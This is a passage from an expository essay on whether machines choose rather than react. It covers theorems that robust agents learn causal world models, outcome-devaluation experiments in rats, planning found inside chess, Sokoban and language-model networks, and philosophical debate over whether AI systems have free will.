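A stored response is enough for one foreseeable change, and a longer list of responses can cover a few more. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment to perform well under a sufficiently large set of changes. Such a model represents what causes what and predicts the effects of interventions.

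Their agents receive a description of each change as an extra input and have to respond well without retraining. This is easier than coping with unannounced changes, so any knowledge the agents need here is also necessary when changes are unannounced. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them to find out which decisions now work best. To judge the patients' risks correctly, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects various diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

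To illustrate the idea behind the proof, suppose the mouse only has to point to a square, and gets the cheese if the cheese is there. The experimenter announces that, with probability r, the cheese will be moved to the left, and that otherwise it will stay where it is. The chance that it is on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (1 − r). A mouse that wants the cheese should point right until this chance drops below 0.5, which happens when r passes 4/9, or about 0.44. An observer who didn't know the original probability could work it out from this switching point, since 0.5 / (1 − 4/9) = 0.9. Richens and Everitt's algorithm uses many such switching points to recover all the causal relationships that affect the agent's success, including those between things the agent never observes.

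The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, such as fixing a variable at one value or shifting it by a set amount, and with random mixtures of such changes.
- The best decision must depend on what the environment is like. If pointing right were always best, the mouse would not need to know anything.
- The agent's decision must not affect the part of the environment that determines its success. This holds for the pointing mouse but not for the mouse on the ice, whose choice affects its position.
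- The environment must not be one of a few finely balanced exceptions, in which changing some variable makes no difference to the agent's expected success.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, so the theory now covers tasks like the mouse's on the ice.

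If the agent always makes the best decision, the recovered model is exact. If it sometimes makes slightly worse decisions, the model is approximate and may leave out weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any of these changes.

### Pursuing many goals

A machine might also show its knowledge by pursuing many different goals in a world that stays the same. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider goals made up of a series of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, and then returning to a charging station. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. For any goal up to depth n, their agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

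They prove that the policy of such an agent contains a world model, in the sense of a list of probabilities for what each action will lead to in each situation. If P is one of these probabilities, an observer can estimate it from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, the agent faces a kind of bet. On the ice, for example, the goal might be to try stepping right 100 times and succeed either at most r times or more than r times, with the agent's first action committing it to one or the other. A step succeeds with probability 0.75, so a competent agent should choose "more than r" when r is small and switch to "at most r" when r is about 75. As with the pointing mouse, we can estimate the probability from the switching point. With P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the estimate's error is at most 0.065 for an agent that can handle goals of depth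 101, and 0.02 at depth 1,001.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results, by contrast, can be optimal even though its policy contains no information about these probabilities. They also argue that the "good regulator theorem", a 1970 result from cybernetics, shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator has a deterministic policy, which might be to do the same thing in every situation. People often take the theorem to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, so that a good thermostat would contain a model of the house.

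The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and with probabilities that never change. It also assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions. A version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

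*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their world. The proof requires the failure rate δ to be less than 1/2, because an agent with a higher rate could choose between the two sides of each bet by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough to recover the model from a deterministic agent. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) proves another version for agents with a partial view, in an environment that an experimenter can repeatedly reset.

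Cifuentes notes that one consequence of the partial-view result is that an agent that can't see anything useful may achieve one of these goals without knowing it. The agent can make one informed choice at the start and then wander at random until it succeeds. The theorem might be false if the agent were penalized for slowness.

A system can be good at many goals without being an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. A frozen policy could achieve every goal in one world and still fail to adapt when its actions started to have different effects. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed world takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose a barometer always falls just as a storm arrives. An agent can use the barometer to plan for storms without knowing whether it causes them. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, the agent needs to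 know that this won't cause a storm.

Richens and colleagues state that their theorems prove only that an agent's policy contains a world model. The theorems don't show that the agent uses this model to plan or make decisions, or what the agent can be said to know. A vast table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain the same model, but a machine using it would only be looking up its answers.

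## Looking inside: stored responses and the weighing of outcomes

On one view, a machine is choosing rather than reacting if it works out its action instead of looking it up. A machine that chooses represents several options, evaluates what each would lead to, and selects one on that basis. An examiner who applies this criterion has to find out how the machine produces its output.

### A machine that only looks things up

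In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for an intelligent person in typed conversation. Its programmers list every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's remarks all make sense. When a judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that line and types the next one. After the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

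Block concluded that this machine has the intelligence of a toaster. The programmers worked out a sensible reply to each remark, and the machine only retrieves what they wrote. If Block is right, even perfect conversation doesn't prove intelligence. The machine is also a counterexample to Dennett's test, under which it would count as having beliefs because attributing them to it predicts its replies so well.

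Nobody could build the machine because its list, like a complete table for chess, would be too long to write out. If the judge makes only 50 remarks, each chosen from 100 possibilities, the list needs 100<sup>50</sup>, or 10<sup>100</sup>, entries. Block's argument requires only that the machine is logically possible, but for anyone examining real machines, size is useful evidence. A frozen Go network takes up very little memory and plays well in positions that never appeared in its training games, so it must be doing more than retrieving stored moves. But it could be applying thousands of rules of thumb about the current position, without considering what any move leads to.

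### Rats that press for food they no longer want

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals, because behavior that looks the same can have different causes. A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants food and expects pressing to produce some. Or past rewards may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement, so that seeing the lever now triggers the press.

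Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated these explanations in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Their method, outcome devaluation, has three stages:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also get a second kind free, whatever they do.
2. The experimenters remove the lever and make the rats averse to one kind of pellet by injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes sickness, after they eat it. Some rats come to dislike the pellets they worked for, and others the free ones.
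3. The experimenters put the lever back, deliver no pellets at all, and count the presses.

The experimenters must withhold the pellets in the last stage, because if pressing still produced them, a rat could learn from the taste that pressing now has a bad result. Without them, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are bad. All the rats press less as time passes without food, so the experimenters compare the two groups. The rats that disliked the pellets they had worked for pressed less than the others, which suggests that they had been pressing to get those pellets.

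In a 1982 paper, Adams varied the amount of training. Before the devaluation, some rats earned 100 pellets by pressing and others earned 500. The aversion to the pellets sharply reduced pressing in the first group but had little effect in the second.

The usual explanation is that pressing begins as a goal-directed action and becomes a habit. In a habit, the lever triggers the press directly. The food strengthened this link during training, but the link can work without the rat thinking of the food, so changing the food's value doesn't affect the pressing.

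The schedule of rewards matters as well as their number. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that habits formed more readily when food became available after varying intervals of time than when it depended on the number of presses. With timed rewards, pressing faster brings hardly any more food, so the rat has less experience of its pressing making a difference. The effect of training is harder to produce in people. In 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training failed to make participants insensitive to devaluation.

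### Stored values and computed values

Reinforcement learning has a similar distinction. A model-free method stores an estimate of the reward that will follow each action in each situation, and picks the action with the highest estimate. A model-based method stores what each action leads to and how much each outcome is worth, and uses these to calculate the values of the actions when it needs them.

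Suppose a rat repeatedly enters a maze with two doors. The left door leads to a room with cheese, worth 10, and the right door to a room with sugar water, worth 6. Each trip takes two steps, going through a door and then eating or drinking. After enough training, both methods assign 10 to the left door and 6 to the right, so the rat goes left under either one. Then, outside the maze, an experimenter makes the rat averse to cheese, which lowers the cheese's value to 0.

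The model-based method calculates that the left door leads to cheese, worth 0, and the right door to sugar water, worth 6, so it takes the right door on the next trip.

The model-free method still has the number 10 stored for the left door. It can change this number only by going there, with a rule such as

new value = old value + ½ × (what followed − old value)

For eating, "what followed" is the reward. For going through a door, it is the stored value of the next step.

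| Trip after the change | Door taken | Stored value of the left door afterwards | Stored value of eating the cheese afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | Left | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Left | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | Right | 5 | 1.25 |

The first bad meal doesn't affect the door's value, because the information moves back only one step per trip. An agent using the model-free method eats the unwanted cheese three times before it changes doors.

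Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain uses both methods and relies on whichever is more certain. Stored values are unreliable after only a few trials but become accurate with long practice, while a long calculation can go wrong at any step. This would explain why Adams's rats switched from one kind of control to the other.

Engineers call a training method model-free if the program they write contains no explicit model of the world. A network trained this way might still learn to predict the consequences of its actions if doing so helps it earn reward. The form of its output is not enough to tell whether it does, because a list of move probabilities can come from stored responses or from weighing outcomes, even when a program draws moves from the list at random.

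### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers use two main tools to look for planning inside networks. The first is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as a future move, from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The second tool tests for use by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

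In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues applied both tools to the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, with the engine's search switched off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn captures it, then checkmates with a rook. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

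Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to look for a particular future move. A probe trained on these activations predicted the square where the player's second move would end, after the opponent's reply. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random parameters.

Jenner and colleagues intervened by running the network on a slightly altered position, for instance with one piece added, and copying the activations for a single square into its run on the original position. When that square was the destination of the second move, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. They excluded the altered square and the destination of the first move, since both were bound to matter. The most influential of the remaining squares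 in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

These results show that the network used information about a later move when it selected the first one. But they cover only a single line of play, in puzzles picked because they seemed to require look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines, as the weighing criterion requires. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the same network can consider more than one line. The network also represented moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the probe was much less accurate at that distance.

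A network can calculate a good move and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would have played had it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer but no longer did by the last. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and found that the network still looked ahead in them. A probe could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved.

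The final layers seemed biased toward safe moves. In a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In the general collection, the network solved 519 more puzzles than before and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

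The network resembles the heavily trained rats, which acted on habit despite what they knew about the food. The comparison has limits, because with the shift the network also solved about a third of the puzzles it hadn't solved at any layer. The shift may therefore help with sacrifices in general, as well as removing whatever overrode the look-ahead. How the network implements its preference for safety is also unknown.

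### A plan for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by a model-free method. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

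For each square of the grid, one of their probes predicted whether the player would step onto it again and from which direction, and another predicted whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Both did far better when given the network's activations than when given only the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start of a game, the decoded plans became more accurate, which suggests that the network used the time to improve them.

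Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They added activations that meant "never step here" along the short route, and others that pointed towards the long one. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. Attempts to redirect a box succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size succeeded in at most 34%.

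The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker than the evidence that it forms and follows them. It comes mainly from examples in which the decoded arrows first follow an obvious but blocked route, then switch to a longer one that works. These changes are hard to explain without some kind of check on whether a route succeeds. But the interventions replaced a plan; they didn't change a predicted consequence to see whether the network would then drop the plan on its own.

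### Rhymes selected in advance

A language model produces one token at a time, so it might write a line of verse without planning how the line will end. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

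*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses this couplet to contrast planning with improvisation, where the model picks a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Lindsey and colleagues found internal features (patterns of activity with an identifiable meaning) for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit".

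Several studies in 2026 looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 of them and divided planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents the coming rhyme early. In backward planning, it selects the words in between so that they lead up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found the first part without much of the second. By altering rhyme features, they could change the rhyme that the larger Qwen-3 models produced. But the words leading up to it hardly adjusted. When they gave a model these words without altering its features, it went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. (This figure is somewhat inflated, because they used only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully.)

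Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe on its own can mislead. They tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than one on the next word. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a run with a different rhyme, for example copying from a line ending in "fear" to one ending in "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of completions to the new rhyme. In all the other models, including the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line, so the information at the line break seems to have been a by-product.

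Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. But they used only five pairs of prompts and note that the model may read the information at the line break only when someone has artificially put it there.

Even the Haiku result doesn't show that the model weighed anything. The model had two candidate endings available and one of them shaped the line, which meets the first and last parts of the criterion. But the experiment didn't show that the model predicted how a line ending in "rabbit" would turn out, or compared that line with one ending in "habit".

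### Two lists of minimum requirements

Two recent proposals try to say in general terms what a system needs inside to be an agent. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems into three classes. Class I systems react to their current input and have no memory. Class II systems have internal states, so their past affects their response, but the rule for combining past and present is fixed. In Class III, the rule itself changes with the system's own activity. If T<sub>t</sub> is the rule at time t and R<sub>t</sub> the system's response, then

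T<sub>t+1</sub> = G(T<sub>t</sub>, R<sub>t</sub>)

where G describes how the rule adapts. Kagan and colleagues hold that an agent must be in Class III, but that being in Class III isn't enough to make something an agent.

The paper excludes the thermostat because a thermostat's rule never changes, although it lists on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, under Class II. Class III isn't very demanding. The paper's example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity.

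The hierarchy also gives conflicting classifications for a frozen network that plans. An ordinary memristor is in Class II because its state changes by a fixed law. The Sokoban network's state also changes by a fixed law once training ends, so by the same reasoning it belongs in Class II and can't be an agent. But the network is recurrent, and Kagan and colleagues list recurrent networks under Class III.

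Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires five elements, each at least partly present:

- **Standing intent:** lasting commitments, which may be inactive for a time.
- **Situated perception:** information about the current situation.
- **Significance appraisal:** an evaluation of how much the situation matters.
- **Constrained selection:** picking the best of the permitted behaviours, which include waiting and doing nothing.
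- **Feedback with revision:** a change in later behaviour because of earlier results.

The thermostat fails because it has no significance appraisal. In Ferreira's account, appraisal has to be a matter of degree and draw on something beyond the current input, such as memory or the expected consequences of an action. Comparing the temperature with a set point meets neither requirement. The set point determines in advance whether, when and how the thermostat will respond, and Ferreira calls such behaviour triggered. A chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations fails for the same reason, but a coding agent passes.

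This proposal comes closer to the weighing criterion, because appraisal includes estimating what the available behaviours would lead to. But it is a theory without experiments, and it scores systems from their specifications and records. A coding agent may write that a command could delete the user's files and then ask for permission. The written prediction may not affect whether the agent asks, just as most of Ma and Rui's models never used the rhyme information that also looked like a sign of weighing. To find out, an examiner would have to change the predicted consequence inside the model and see whether the agent still asked.

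Both proposals require a system to change with experience, but the weighing criterion doesn't. A chess network that compared ten lines of play and picked the best would have weighed its options even if it learned nothing from the result. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, focus on weighing and define agency by a chain in which a system updates its beliefs, evaluates possible courses of action in light of its preferences, selects one and acts. Their models store beliefs and preferences as separate, labelled quantities, so an observer can check each link. Trained networks have no such labels, so researchers must look for these quantities with probes and interventions.

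### Choices worked out beforehand

It may be a mistake to require every choice to involve a fresh weighing of outcomes. A frog that stopped to compare the results of striking and not striking would miss the fly. It has evolved a response that usually works, and a network can acquire one through training. People also rely on stored choices. Someone who decided years ago never to drive after drinking doesn't reconsider at each party, and we wouldn't say that calling a taxi is just a reaction.

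Leela's network is a clear example of a stored response that came from weighing outcomes. During training, a search tries out continuations from each position, and the program adjusts the network to favour the moves the search explored most, so the network learns to reproduce the results of the search's comparisons. Weighing must also take some values as given. The model-based method in the maze calculated the value of each door, but took the value of sugar water from memory.

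A defender of the criterion can answer that it matters who did the weighing and whether they can do it again. Block's programmers did the weighing for his machine, which can't revise any of its replies. The person who calls a taxi made the rule themselves and could reconsider it in an emergency. Adams's heavily trained rats are somewhere in between, since they probably first pressed because they wanted the food, but kept pressing after they stopped wanting it.

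These cases suggest applying the criterion to particular outputs instead of whole systems. The same rat can press for a reason after 100 rewards and out of habit after 500, and the same chess network may look ahead in one position and rely on a general preference for safety in the next. The complete Leela engine combines both, because its search starts from the network's preferences and then checks them. Sandmann and colleagues found that the engine solves the forgotten puzzles when given enough search. The final layer's preferences slow it down on those puzzles but help on the ones where the network's first choice was already right.

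## Could the machine have done otherwise? Options, randomness and control

A deterministic chess engine that compares ten moves and plays the best one seems to have had nine others open to it, even though its code, its memory and the position on the board fixed the move before the comparison started. The same puzzle about people is the problem of free will. Compatibilists think free will can exist in a deterministic world, and Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers took this view. Some compatibilists hold that a free agent need not have been able to do otherwise, but List, also a compatibilist, thinks this ability is necessary.

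### Three conditions

List counts a system as having free will if it meets three conditions:

1. It is an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. It has alternative possibilities, meaning more than one course of action that it could take.
3. It has causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

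A competent adult who signs a contract in normal circumstances presumably meets all three, and a sleepwalker who hurts someone does not. The list leaves out stronger demands, such as control over everything that shaped one's character. No human could meet them, and judges don't ask for them.

In List's view, we can conclude that a machine meets the conditions if we have good explanatory reasons to treat it as meeting them. As with agency, List takes these reasons as evidence, not as a definition. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter could have voted for several parties, compared them in light of a goal and chose one on that basis. Anyone who explains a machine's behaviour in the same way already assumes that it has options.

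This argument makes the second condition follow from the first, which seems too easy. List denies that people who act out of compulsion have free will. Yet we can explain a compulsive hand-washer's behavior quite well by saying that she wants clean hands and believes soap will clean them. To exclude her, List needs a separate account of what is possible for an agent.

### Many internal states behind one description

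List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, distinguishes what is physically possible from what is possible for an agent. Suppose a delivery robot stops at a fork in the road. Its engineers describe it as wanting to deliver a parcel and believing that both roads are open. Three complete states of its memory, *a*, *b* and *c*, fit this description equally well:

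| Complete state at the fork | Next complete state | Description of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *d* | On the left road |
| *b* | *e* | On the left road |
| *c* | *f* | On the right road |

Each complete state leads to exactly one other, so the robot is deterministic. But the description "wants to deliver the parcel and believes that both roads are open" is compatible with going either left or right.

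In List's formal version, a history h gives the system's state at every moment, and h<sub>t</sub> is the part up to time t. A system is deterministic if any two possible histories that agree up to some time t also agree afterwards, that is, if h<sub>t</sub> = h′<sub>t</sub> implies h = h′. A function σ maps each complete state to its description. Here σ(*a*) = σ(*b*) = σ(*c*), so two histories can have the same descriptions up to the fork and different ones afterwards, even though histories with the same complete states up to any given time never diverge.

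A language agent can also be in many internal states that fit the same description. The program that runs the model usually generates its "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. The context and the seed together determine the output, but several outputs are possible given the context alone. Even if the program always picks the most probable token, a user can word the same request in many ways, and an agent we would describe as having the same goal and beliefs may act differently depending on the wording.

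List supports this choice of level with the linguist Angelika Kratzer's observation that "can" is always short for "can, in view of something". We can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of our budget. Someone who says that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar means in view of Brutus's capacities as an agent, not in view of the position of every particle in Rome.

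Older compatibilists often said that people could have done otherwise if they would have succeeded had they tried. List rejects this because someone whose obsession with hand-washing makes it impossible even to try anything else would still count as able to do otherwise. On List's account, she lacks free will if her psychological state leaves her only one possible action, whatever is true at the physical level, so psychological determinism rules out free will.

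Critics think the extra possibilities come from leaving out physical details. Jesús Zamora, commenting on List's Brains Blog post *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, compares the argument to a weather report that gives the temperature and pressure for every square metre of the Earth's surface. The report may not settle whether it will rain tomorrow, but that only means it is incomplete. *Agency in Physics* (2020) similarly concludes that agency is "nothing else than ignoring some physical links". In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) uses a probabilistic model to argue that, on List's own assumptions, physical determinism also rules out doing otherwise at the level of agents.

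List replies in the blog post that this objection only repeats that the system is deterministic at the lower level, which nobody denied. If our best theories of behaviour need options, then options are as real as anything else those theories need. List can also accept what Zamora says about the weather, because the atmosphere has no goals and so fails the first condition anyway.

The objection is stronger against machines than against people, because an engineer can save a program's complete state and replay it. If the engineer finds that the robot was in state *c*, she knows that this robot would go right every time. But she learns little from this about what other robots with the same goal and beliefs will do. To predict that, she still needs the description with two possible outcomes.

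Nothing in the robot's goal or beliefs explains why it went right, so its turn looks like an accident. List answers a similar worry by separating what an agent can do from what it has reason to do. When Martin Luther refused to withdraw his criticism of the Catholic Church, he could have withdrawn it, but only by betraying his values. An agent can also have options and still be predictable. List never orders alcohol in restaurants, and friends can predict this, but List still has a choice each time. The third condition covers whether a system took an option for a reason.

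### When an intention makes the difference

For a mental state to be what List calls a difference-making cause of an action, two counterfactuals must be true:

1. Without that state, the person would not have performed the action.
2. With that state in other similar circumstances, the person would also have performed it.

If a committee member raises an arm because they intend to vote "yes", they would not have raised it without that intention, and given the intention, they would still have raised it if the chair had called the vote a minute later.

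The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that mental states can't be causes in this way, because the underlying brain state is already enough to produce the action. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, answer with an example from Stephen Yablo. A pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson was enough to produce the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet one, so the difference-maker was the target's being red, not its being crimson.

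List and Menzies apply this to an experiment in which researchers used recordings of monkeys' neurons to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many patterns of individual firings can encode the same intention. The intention is like red and the exact pattern is like crimson, because a slightly different pattern would have produced the same reach.

A thermostat passes both counterfactuals. Suppose the room is at 19 °C, the dial is at 20 °C and the heater is on, and we treat the set point as the thermostat's intention, as in McCarthy's test. The heater would have been off if the dial had been at 15 °C, and it would still have been on if the dial had been at 20 °C on a slightly colder day. But "the metal strip is touching the contact" passes both counterfactuals equally well, so talk of intentions adds nothing. List concludes that we shouldn't ascribe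 free will to a system unless treating it as a choice-making agent explains it clearly better than not doing so, which excludes the thermostat.

Suppose a language agent has to book one of two flights. One costs €180 and lands in the evening, and the other costs €240 and lands at noon. The user asks for the cheapest, and the agent books the €180 flight. To check the first counterfactual, an examiner resets the agent and asks for the earliest arrival instead. If the agent still books the €180 flight, the intention to save money probably wasn't the cause. To check the second, the examiner asks for the cheapest flight in different words and reverses the order of the search results. If the agent now books the €240 flight, it may have been picking whichever flight was listed first.

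If the agent passes both checks, neither the exact wording of the request nor the exact activity in the network made the difference, since both varied while the booking stayed the same. However, the examiner changed an instruction, which gives only indirect evidence about an intention. A stricter test would change the network's internal representation of the goal. List and Menzies also limit their account to deterministic causes. An agent that books the cheap flight in 97 runs out of 100 fails the second counterfactual, so the test needs a probabilistic version.

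### Martela's two agents

In 2025, Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, claimed that some current AI systems have free will, a claim List doesn't make. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* reprints the abstract of Martela's paper, which applies List's conditions to Voyager, a language agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain either one is to assume that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he thinks this applies broadly to today's agents built on language models.

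*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) quotes Voyager's long-term goal as "discovering as many diverse things as possible". According to *Voyager* (2023), the agent's program prompts the model again with feedback from the game, errors from the code the model wrote, and the model's own check on whether a task succeeded. Someone who knows only this loop can predict that Voyager will try again after an error. Knowing its goal and what it has already found helps to predict what it will look for next.

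List's counterfactuals suggest also testing Voyager with a different goal. If researchers told it to collect as much wood as possible, it should stop exploring once it had found a good forest. If it kept looking for new items, the stated goal would not be guiding it.

Spitenik is weaker evidence because an author who invents a drone also decides what it can do. Spitenik can illustrate the three conditions but can't show that any real drone meets them.

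Martela says these agents have functional free will, meaning that an observer has to assume they have free will to understand and predict them. Martela doesn't say they have physical free will, which would mean that their intentions alter physical chains of causes. *Can AI systems have free will?* rejects this distinction because it could make functional free will look like a lesser kind, whereas List thinks free will exists only at the level of agents.

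According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela judges from the outside because we can never observe anything from the inside. For machines this is only partly true. Researchers can't observe a network's experience, if it has any, but they can read and change its internal activity, and they have found evidence of planning in some networks. Such findings could strengthen or weaken Martela's case.

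Park and colleagues, who built a similar system, the simulated town of Smallville, were more cautious. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) notes that they compared the town's residents to animated Disney characters and wrote that the residents' behaviours "do not imply genuine agency". Their opinion doesn't settle the matter, but it shows that an agent can be easy to describe in terms of plans and wishes even when its builders aren't convinced it has genuine agency.

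List's standard may count more machines as choosing than List intends. List excludes chess computers, arguing that we can describe one as a rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning choice. But a short version of this rule has to include an instruction like "play the move with the highest score", and List concedes in a footnote that this may not really get rid of choice. A version without scores would be an impossibly long table. So it is unclear why Voyager should meet the standard when a chess engine, which compares its moves, does not.

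List also suggests that if an AI system is too complex for any practical explanation except an intentional one, attributing free will to it seems warranted, as it does for people. Complexity alone can't be enough, since a hurricane is also too complex to track molecule by molecule. The intentional explanation must also account for the system's behavior, and still do so when someone changes the system's goal.

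### How a language model draws its next token

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models have no free will of the kind that matters for responsibility. Part of the argument concerns how they produce text. Suppose that the flight-booking agent has found the €180 flight and the model's next token will name a tool. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A setting called the temperature divides the scores first. With only three candidates, the result might be:

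| Token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| search | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| ask | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

A low temperature favours the most probable token, and a high one makes the probabilities more even. The program may also drop unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold. At temperature 1, setting k to 2 or the threshold to 0.9 would remove "ask" and leave "book" with a probability of 0.73 and "search" with 0.27.

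The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.73, the agent books the flight, and otherwise it searches again. If the number is 0.40 on one run and 0.81 on the next, the agent books the first time and searches the second, although the request, the flights and the scores are the same. The random number has no connection with what the user wants or what the agent has found. It makes the result harder to predict but, as Keshet argues, doesn't make the agent any more its author.

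List would agree, since List's account of free will requires options and control, not chance. Greedy decoding, in which the program skips the draw and always takes the top token, also supports Keshet. If the draw made the agent a chooser, changing this one setting would turn it into a mere mechanism.

Keshet also argues that no choice occurs earlier, when the network computes the scores, because the scores reflect statistical regularities in text and no deliberation produces them. In Keshet's view, the same is true of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps or compare several candidate answers. They may select the most frequent answer, but they don't recognise the candidates as competing reasons.

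This claim is partly empirical, and the look-ahead in Leela's chess network shows that the form of the output can't establish it. Keshet's account of training covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict human text. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own text and receives rewards based on the results.

### Meaning and commitment

The rest of Keshet's argument is more philosophical and starts from the premise that only an agent capable of commitments can be morally responsible. Someone who deceives a friend has committed to a course of action and has to answer for it, while someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has not committed to anything. Commitment requires intrinsic intentionality, which means that the agent's thoughts are about things for the agent itself and not only for an observer. It also requires the ability to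 regard actions as one's own. Keshet holds that this kind of agency is the free will that responsibility needs, and that language models meet neither requirement and so can't be morally responsible.

Keshet illustrates intrinsic intentionality by comparing a person who sees a dog in a yard with a thermometer that reads 22 °C. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. If the room is at 18 °C, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet classes language models with the thermometer, following Searle's view that artefacts get their meaning from us.

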